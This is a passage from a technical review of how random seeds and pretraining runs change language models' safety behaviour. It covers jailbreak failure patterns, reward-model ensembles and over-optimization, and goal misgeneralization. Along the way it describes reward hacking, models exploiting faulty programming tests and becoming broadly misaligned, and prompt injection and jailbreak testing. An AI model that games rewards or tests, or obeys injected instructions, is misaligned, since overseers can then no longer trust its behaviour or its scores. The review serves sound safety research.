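Some of this gap is due to chance in the test, because the models sampled their answers. With a rate near 77% on 440 requests, sampling could produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such results would typically span less than 5 points. So most of the 9-point gap probably comes from training. It is also the largest gap among 20 combinations of model, data and number of passes, so it does not show what a developer should normally expect.

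The increase in harmfulness appeared with every seed in the study, so one seed would have been enough to detect it. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models also fulfilled more unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed could have found the opposite.

Another possibility is that a model's behaviour depends more on its pretraining than on its fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination.

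Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but the models' overall patterns of bias depended more on which pretrained model they came from than on their instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, so the groups overlapped considerably in both cases.

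OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining data, architecture and size, and the study used only one pretraining run of each. It therefore cannot show whether a second OLMo, pretrained on the same text, would have had the same biases.

### Pretraining twice on the same data

Researchers had repeated pretraining before. MultiBERTs (2022) provided several pretraining runs of BERT, an older model that does not generate text, and PolyPythias (2025) covered fifty pretraining runs of text-generating models. Studies of such runs found that models with nearly equal accuracy could disagree on individual predictions and differ in measured biases. None of those models had learned to refuse harmful requests.

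Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, extended this work to refusals. They used DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes, each a body of text prepared with particular rules for filtering, removing duplicates and mixing sources. For each recipe, DataDecide has three pretraining runs of a model with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. The researchers post-trained each of these 75 models twice, with two different seeds, to make 150 models. The post-training was supervised fine-tuning that included safety examples, followed by DPO.

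Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for a total of nearly 10 million answers. The classifier WildGuard identified refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. The correlation between two models' failure rates showed whether they failed on the same prompts.

Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers corrected for this noise with a standard formula:

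corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' failure rates. A reliability is the expected correlation between two separate sets of 20 answers from the same model. If both were 0.95, for example, a measured correlation of 0.76 would become 0.80.

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's failure rates that the other model's rates could predict.

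| What the two models share | Correlation | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 97% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 66% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 61% |

Changing the post-training seed had almost no effect on which prompts a model failed on. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. These three changes ranked in the same order by size of effect for all 25 recipes.

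Some prompts are harder than others for every model, which explains part of the agreement between unrelated models. To remove this shared part, the analysis used a subset of 1,212 prompts that combined 300 requests with 91 templates, and subtracted the average effect of each request and each template for each model. The gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

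The gap was about as large in smaller models, at 0.204 with 150 million parameters and 0.211 with 300 million, and it remained when the researchers used different safety examples. The classifier is a weaker part of the evidence because it missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, which a check against human labels reduced to about 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The gap was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the classifier's labels on the same answers. The interval around the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but it excludes zero.

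A safety test of one model predicts which prompts will succeed against a model from another training run better than it predicts which template will be most effective. The 10% of prompts that most often succeeded against one model succeeded 93% as often against a model from another run on the same data, so a list of difficult prompts remains useful. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

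The pattern of failures was specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and matched it to whichever model trained with the other post-training seed had the most similar failure rates. All 75 matches were correct. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average. A similar method for identifying the data recipe was right in 24 of 50 cases.

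### The same seed can produce a different model

The seed does not determine how the hardware rounds its calculations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. The processors used for training (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs.

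Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 1B models twice more with its original seed, so the starting weights and data order were identical. After the same post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For this data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

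Differences in GPUs and software do not seem to be the main reason the runs differ. The two new runs used the same type of hardware and software, but they correlated at 0.851 with each other, only slightly more than with the original run (0.839 and 0.842), which used different GPUs and software.

A shorter experiment tracked how runs with the same seed drifted apart. After the first training step, the weights already differed by a few millionths of their overall size. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the distance between the original model and the first rerun was 94% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, did not make the models' failures measurably more alike.

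A developer who loses a model's weights therefore cannot count on recovering the same model by retraining with the same seed. Some software settings force calculations to happen in a fixed order, which could make a run repeatable, but the resulting model would be no more typical of what the training recipe produces. Chang and colleagues cite research on image classifiers in which changing one bit of one starting weight, and nothing else, produced about as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness.

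### Which prompts a model fails on and how often it fails

The data recipe had little effect on which prompts a model failed on but a large effect on how often it failed overall. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the 150 models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with intervals of 12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the seed.

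The two findings are compatible because a correlation ignores the average level. Consider three hypothetical models tested on three prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Y | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Z | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

X and Y have a correlation of 1, although Y fails much more often. X and Z fail equally often, but their correlation is −1.

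In the real models, some post-training seeds made a model refuse slightly more often across most prompts, and others slightly less often, but the pattern across prompts didn't change much. A new pretraining run changed that pattern more, making the model weaker on some prompts and stronger on others.

Such changes mostly cancel out in an average. Suppose a new run moves the failure rate on each of 3,212 prompts up or down by 20 points at random. The average would typically move by only 20/√3,212 = 0.35 points. If a new data recipe instead raised the rate on every prompt by 3 points, the average would rise by 3 points and the correlation would stay the same. In real runs, failure rates on similar prompts tend to move together, so the changes cancel less fully. This may explain why the pretraining run still accounts for about a third of the variance in the average.

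A developer who wants to reduce the overall failure rate has good reason to compare data recipes. To find out which prompts a particular model fails on, the developer has to test that model or another from the same pretraining run.

### Seed comparisons in larger models

Studies of larger models usually repeat only post-training, because pretraining costs too much. Many use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

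In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write in a different style and measured what else changed. One test had 8,139 questions about social groups, none with enough information to answer. The correct reply was "unknown", but the original model chose a specific answer 18.6% of the time. Han fine-tuned the model on four versions of the training responses, with three random seeds each. The table shows the change in the share of specific answers, in percentage points.

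| Training responses | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original long responses | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
| The same responses, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
| Short responses in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short responses that kept expressions of doubt | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

With the long responses, all three models gave fewer specific answers than the original model, and with the new style all three gave more. With the last version, whether the number rose or fell depended on the seed. If Han had trained that version only once, the study could have reported either an improvement or a deterioration.

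The test itself contributed little to this spread. Han also measured how often models gave a stereotyped answer to these questions. Retesting the same model changed that rate by 0.013 points, and retesting it on a different type of GPU changed it by 0.098 points.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After comparing several data sets and training methods, they repeated one configuration with new seeds. Its three scores on 1,000 questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or method, so they withdrew five conclusions. One finding about the training method held up because they had tested it across 15 separately trained models.

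Some other behaviours changed much less. With all three seeds, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. The run with 41% also had the low score, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect a failure to follow the requested format. If one behaviour is stable across seeds, that is therefore only weak evidence that others are.

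Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B, rewarding the model for passing faulty programming tests, which it could do by exploiting loopholes. Learning to exploit them led to emergent misalignment, or broad bad behaviour beyond the training task. The researchers had hoped to prevent this by first training the model on documents that described such exploits as acceptable.

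Adding the documents did not work. On a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

Jose and Stastny's main chart pools the test results from several runs. Pooling can make the error bars too narrow because it understates the variation between runs. An appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run.

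That analysis used a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the runs would produce a difference as large as the real one. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways. The real division produced the largest difference, so the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Han's comparison of the new style with the original long responses gave this value. The two groups did not overlap, but this test could not have given a result below the usual 5% threshold.

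### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing one model from each of two data recipes can give the wrong answer about which recipe produces safer models. When Chang and colleagues compared single models for every pair of recipes, 23.4% of the comparisons contradicted the ranking based on all six models per recipe. A single model's average failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another.

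The number of models needed for each recipe is approximately

n = 2 · ( (z₁ + z₂) · s / Δ )²

where s is the standard deviation between models trained on the same recipe, and Δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the recipes do not differ. The value z₂ = 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ.

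With s = 3.44 and Δ = 5 points,

n = 2 · ( (1.96 + 0.84) · 3.44 / 5 )² = 7.4

The developer therefore needs 8 models per recipe, or 16 in total. If the developer also has to estimate s from these models, the number rises to about 9 per recipe. Detecting a difference of 3 points would require 21 models per recipe, and a difference of 2 points would require 47.

Each of these models needs its own pretraining run. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain one 1B model but only about 30 to post-train it. Pretraining once per recipe and repeating only the post-training would therefore take much less compute, but it would not reduce the variance from pretraining. By the shares above, that variance is 32/(32 + 19) = 63% of the variance within a recipe, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With one pretraining run per recipe, a developer could reliably detect only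 differences of about 11 points or more, even with unlimited post-training runs.

The formula also requires a good estimate of s, which a few runs cannot provide. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three scores. At that value, they would need 11 runs per group for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed per group could be from 3 to about 400.

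The calculation also assumes that results scatter fairly evenly around an average. The Greek scores look more like two normal runs and one failure, although three scores are too few to be sure. Reinforcement learning runs can also fall into distinct groups. Jose and Stastny report that misalignment rose only in runs that learned to exploit the tests.

When bad outcomes are rare, a developer may need many runs to see even one. If one run in ten turned out badly, eight runs would contain no bad ones 43% of the time. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

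### From small models to frontier models

Developers rarely pretrain a frontier model twice, so direct evidence of variation between runs comes mostly from small models. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a 7B model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Comparing two recipes with eight runs each would take 240,000 GPU-hours at that size, and far more for frontier models.

There is reason to expect some of the findings to carry over to larger models. Rounding differences occur at every scale. The gap between models from the same run and models from different runs showed no clear trend from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. Itzhak and colleagues found that, at 7 and 11 billion parameters, behaviour depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data, although they could not separate the pretraining run from its data. The studies at 27, 35 and 70 billion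 parameters show that chance in post-training still matters in larger models.

The exact figures are much less likely to carry over to frontier models, which go through longer and more varied post-training, often with extensive reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement-learning stages of the recipe they followed because those stages added no safety data. More post-training could make models from different pretraining runs more alike or add new differences. Larger models might also learn more consistent rules from the same text. No experiment has yet repeated the pretraining of a frontier model to test these possibilities.

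Frontier models also refuse more reliably than these 1B models, so variation between runs would look different. If two models each fail on 1% of 3,212 prompts, their overall scores are identical, but their lists of about 32 failures could be the same or have nothing in common. A small difference in overall failure rates would therefore not show whether the models fail on the same prompts.

A developer can still measure how the model it plans to release behaves without a second training run. Chance in pretraining matters more when the developer credits a change in behaviour to a new data recipe, or relies on old safety tests after pretraining a replacement. Based on evidence from 1B models, results about specific prompts should largely hold if the developer repeats the same post-training. After a new pretraining run, even on the same data, the developer would have to search for the model's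 weaknesses again.

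## Reward models trained twice on the same data

Training a reward model again on the same data with a different random seed produces a different model. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out preference pairs, which contain responses much like those the annotators compared. They then train a policy to get high scores from the reward model, and the policy starts to produce responses unlike any in the test. Two reward models that did equally well on the test can score these new responses very differently.

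### How optimization finds a reward model's mistakes

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy generates 16 equally good answers to the paracetamol question, and the reward model gives each the right score plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system then returns the answer with the highest error, which averages 1.77. That average rises to 2.51 with 100 answers and 3.24 with 1,000, so the winning score increases even though the answers are no better.

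Here the search only wastes effort. It does harm when the errors grow as responses become more unusual, for example in these steps:

1. Annotators choose the longer response slightly more often, because it tends to contain more useful detail.
2. The reward model learns to score longer responses higher. This works on held-out pairs, whose lengths are similar.
3. The policy writes longer responses, and at first both the score and the real quality go up.
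4. The responses become longer than any in the data. The reward model has no evidence about such lengths and keeps adding points.
5. The score continues to rise while people like the responses less and less.

This is reward over-optimization, also called reward hacking. A good fit to the preference data does not prevent it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model also has to be reliable wherever the optimization will search. The KL penalty slows over-optimization, but it also holds back good changes.

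### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ because of chance in training. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on the same labelled data with different random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. The pretraining runs differed by slightly more than a seed because they drew different samples from one large body of text.

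The models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. Those with 3 billion parameters picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. For dialogues, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

The researchers then used each model for best-of-n selection and had the others score the responses it picked. The others gave these responses lower scores than the model that picked them, as the selection effect above predicts. But models from a different pretraining run scored them significantly lower than models from the same run, and this gap did not disappear in the larger models. Reward models from one pretraining run therefore share some of their mistakes, which fits the finding that models from one pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreaks. Two reward models from different runs also disagreed more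 than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, although in some of those cases the two picks were probably about equally good.

At regular intervals during reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most with a weak KL penalty. It was also lower when the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. Part of the fall may have occurred because preference training makes a policy's answers more alike, and five nearly identical summaries are hard to rank consistently. The best-of-n comparison avoids this problem because its policy stayed the same.

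Test accuracy can mislead in another way. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a perfectly accurate reward model trained the policy less well than some less accurate models did. The perfectly accurate model gave the policy's responses very similar scores.

### Subtracting the disagreement

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the mean minus the standard deviation, and the median.

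Suppose five reward models score two responses. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B gets 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5. The means are 2.0 and 2.5. B's scores differ from their mean by 1.5, 1.0, −2.0, −1.5 and 1.0. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences, 2.1, so the standard deviation is √2.1 ≈ 1.45. A's variance is 0.004 and its standard deviation is about 0.06.

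| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 3.50 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.94 | 1.05 | A |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 2.00 | 2.29 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 1.45 | A |

Response A scores higher than B once the developer subtracts more than 0.36 standard deviations from each mean. The right multiple depends on how extensively the policy searches for high-scoring responses. If the two responses were chosen in advance and the errors average out to zero, comparing the means alone is more reliable, and B is the better choice. Among thousands of candidates, a top-scoring response with a high mean and a wide spread is more likely to have won because of an error that raised its score. Subtracting a larger multiple reduces this risk, but it also rejects some unusual responses that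 are better.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a setup introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large "gold" reward model labels the preference pairs in place of human annotators. The researchers train smaller reward models on those labels, then track the gold score while they optimize against the smaller models. Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models, fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different seeds, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels.

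With flipped labels and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, selecting responses by their mean score led to over-optimization, while using the lowest score or a variance penalty prevented a decline. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and got more modest results. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from different pretraining runs reached 90%. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them. In reinforcement learning,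 ensembles made over-optimization less common but did not prevent it. PaLM 2 detected more of it than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles.

The source of the labels may explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues added label errors at random, and separately trained models may respond to random errors differently. They also used the gold model to define quality, so any bias it had counted as correct. Human labels, however, can contain a systematic bias that every member of an ensemble learns.

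### Variance-aware training

A developer can also leave the score unchanged and restrict how far the policy moves toward responses whose scores are uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by σ², the variance of its scores across the ensemble. The policy can therefore change freely where the scores are close together, but the same change brings a larger penalty where they vary more.

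The researchers first measured how much ten identically configured reward models disagreed. The models shared one copy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and differed only in the final layer that turns its activations into a score. After they were trained on about 50,000 preference pairs, the typical variance between their scores for one response was about 4, on a scale from 1 to 20.

Much of that disagreement does not affect which response wins, because one model can score every response higher than another model does and still rank them the same way. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024; later revised) reports a median variance for chat responses of 3.81 for the scores themselves but 1.38 for the difference between two responses' scores. For reasoning questions, the medians were 4.44 and 0.01.

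Ten final layers on a shared network also provide little evidence about what ten full training runs would do, because the layers cannot disagree about anything the shared network fails to represent. But these layers were trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting values.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the training method by training 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-aware penalty for each combination of policy and reward source. The table gives the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model.

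| Policy | Source of the rewards | Ordinary | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

Both methods gave about the same average quality, so the gain was a smaller chance of a bad outcome. The four large differences are clear. The paper reports p-values of 0.03 to 0.04 for the three small differences, but with 80 policies in each group, a difference of 5 to 7 points gives a p-value of about 0.2.

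Only the first row involves an ensemble. In the other rows, an LLM judge gave a range of scores meant to reflect how people would differ. The researchers trained on a random score from that range and treated the midpoint as the true score, so the errors averaged zero by design. Multiplying the penalty by a variance above 1 also strengthens it, which may explain some of the steadier results.

The paper proves that, in a simplified model of training, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise with zero mean, known variance and no correlation between responses. It does not cover a bias that all the reward models share or guarantee a higher average reward.

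A separate theorem in the paper gives the best policy as

π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / (β σ²(x, y)) )

where R is the estimated reward. This formula has a flaw. With β = 1 and the five scores above, the exponent is 500 for A and 1.2 for B, so A wins easily. If every reward model had scored every response 3 points lower, the exponents would be −250 and −0.24, and B would win, although the preferences would be the same. The experiments used the penalty itself, which does not have this problem.

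The revised 2024 paper subtracts a weighted average of the rewards before dividing by the variance. With only two candidates, this always moves the policy toward the one with the higher mean, here B. Greater uncertainty makes the step smaller. With many candidates, the method also gives more weight to responses whose scores are more certain.

This paper also tested larger policies. The rewards came from 20 final layers trained on top of a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences. Each training run used one of the 20 layers for its reward and the other 19 to estimate the uncertainty. With the loosest limit on how far the policy could move, ordinary training made Qwen2.5-7B worse than its starting point in 64% of runs, compared with 5% for the new method. For Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 38% and 25%. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the score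 did about as well as ordinary training.

The reward models in this test were weak, with 58.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. The reported comparison does not include training on the average of all 20 models, so it does not show whether variance-aware training beats a plain ensemble. In the paper's simulations, the method needed enough reward models to estimate the variance. The chance of a worse policy was 3.4% when training ignored uncertainty, 2.3% when the variance was estimated from five models, and 5.2% when it was estimated from three.

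### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose the five reward models also score response C, a padded answer that deserves 1.5. All five overrate length and give it about 1.5 points too many, so their scores are 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0. The standard deviation is 0.06, and subtracting it leaves C with 2.94, still well above A and B. A variance-aware penalty would therefore do little to stop the policy from moving toward C.

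Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind in their ensembles, even when the members came from different pretraining runs. About 8% of the dialogue responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Training against the individual members produced similar changes. The researchers suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a response is far from their training data.

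Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. Let each reward model's error be c + u, where c is common to all J models and u is specific to one, with all these parts independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected variance between the models' scores = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The second expression does not contain c, so disagreement between the models does not measure the error they share. Adding models reduces only the part of the error that comes from u. If c and u have equal variance, averaging five models reduces the error variance as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones would, and averaging 100 reduces it as much as averaging 1.98.

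A developer cannot determine c from the scores alone. Five scores near 3.0 are equally consistent with a response whose true quality is 3.0 and with one whose true quality is 1.5 that all five models overrate by 1.5. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer. If that measure is noisy, its noise cannot be distinguished from a common error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. The covariance between the two sets of estimated errors is then free of this noise, apart from sampling error.

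*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that gains on a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on the starting model's responses. Averaging the reward models brings the learned reward closer to the true one by cancelling errors that differ between the models, but it doesn't remove errors they share.

Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model on school mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four models as its reward: itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral. Training was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but it later fell while the average verdict kept rising. This does not prove that all four evaluators made the same mistake, because the trained model could have raised the average by exploiting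 only one or two of them.

### What ensembles cost and what they detect

In the ensembles that take the least compute to train, the members share almost all their weights. Banerjee and colleagues spent 51 hours on four GPUs fine-tuning the shared Gemma model and 7 more training its ten final layers. An ensemble that varies the fine-tuning seed needs one fine-tuning run per member, and one that varies the pretraining run also needs a pretraining run per member. Based on the compute that Chang and colleagues used for 1B models, and assuming that a reward model takes as much compute to fine-tune as their policies did, five members would take about 900 GPU-hours in total if they shared one pretraining run and about 3,900 if each had its own. Each separate model also has to score every response that the policy generates during training.

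*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute. One comparison it covers found that ensembles made with LoRA fine-tuning protected better against over-optimization than separate final layers did. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one. Scoring then takes little compute, but the merged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer see where the original models disagree.

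In the summarization test, varying the fine-tuning seed raised the win rate by 2 points over a single model. Varying the pretraining run as well added another 2.7 points, but doing so would be hard to justify unless a developer already had several pretrained models. Disagreement among the reward models can still show which responses need a human check, though imperfectly. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier research by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

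Some common errors are much easier to find by reading the policy's responses. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the lists this way, then counted them with a simple text search, which works only after someone has noticed the pattern. New human ratings of the policy's latest responses can also reveal a decline in quality that nobody has yet traced to a particular feature, provided that the raters do not share the bias in the original labels.

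## Experiments that change the setting after training

New ratings of a model's responses can reveal a fault only if the prompts trigger it. A model may respond well to every kind of prompt its developer collected but badly to other kinds. Researchers look for such faults by aligning a model in one setting and testing it in another. They may change the inputs, train the model further on something else, or vary whether the model appears to be in a test.

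### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer wants a model to withhold paracetamol dose figures from users who seem to be at risk, and all the training prompts are single messages. On those prompts, the intended rule almost always gives the same result as a simpler rule of withholding the figures if the latest message mentions distress. The two rules differ when a user describes despair early in a conversation and asks a neutral question about the dose twenty messages later.

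If the two rules differ on 0.1% of 10,000 training examples, only 10 examples favour the intended rule over the simpler one. A large network could memorise those 10 as exceptions. If one label in five is wrong, two of the 10 would be mislabelled on average. Testing on similar prompts would do little to reveal which rule the model had learned. A held-out test of 1,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of including none on which the rules differ, and a model that had learned the simpler rule would score about 99.9% on average. If the rules differ on 5% of requests after release because real conversations are longer, the simpler rule would fail on 50,000 of every million requests.

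Goal misgeneralization occurs when the training data fit more than one rule, and the model learns the wrong one and follows it competently in a new setting. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

A model can fail in a new setting because the task is too hard for it or because it learned the wrong goal. To separate these explanations, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents in small simulated environments by both the true goal and a proxy goal that was never used in training. Where the two goals differed, agents that did badly by the true goal still did well by the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing something else.

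The paper's remedy is minimax regret training, which looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible score and its own. A rare level on which the agent fails can therefore outweigh thousands on which it succeeds. In the paracetamol example, this would give the 10 decisive examples far more influence. However, the method can only correct for differences that appear somewhere in the training levels, and a developer cannot list every kind of conversation in advance.

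### New languages, longer conversations and tools

Language is a natural shift to test, because users already write to models in many languages. If 4% of 10,000 training examples were not in English, about the share in the InstructGPT data, and they were spread evenly over 40 languages, each language would have 10 examples. The model would have to learn from those 10 whether a safety rule depends on the meaning of a request or on its English wording. Translating English test prompts would expose some failures, but a translated question about a medicine may differ from the way someone in Manila would ask it.

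Long conversations also change the inputs gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that developers can misjudge a model's everyday behaviour if they look only at how often it refuses and how it answers isolated prompts. A model may answer well at first but give harmful information after the user slowly changes the context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes tests in which a user's harmful intent is usually clear only from the conversation as a whole. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests.

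OpenAI also tested how far its training against attacks carried over. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attempts, up from 96.23%. If the attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%. But OpenAI generated these attacks with the same automated approach it used in training, so the setting changed little.

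The jailbreak tests involved a larger shift. One used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra did better than earlier models on this set, but the set exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. In another test, held-out attackers adapted to the model's replies over several turns, and OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test, which is better evidence that the training generalises.

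When a model uses tools, one wrong choice can affect what it does next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that over a long task, a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can influence many actions before anyone notices. If the two objectives led to different actions in 1% of steps, and the steps were independent, about 63% of 100-step tasks would contain at least one wrong action. One remedy is to reward each step separately. The paper finds that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where a step can be checked by itself, and does not show that the method detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout.

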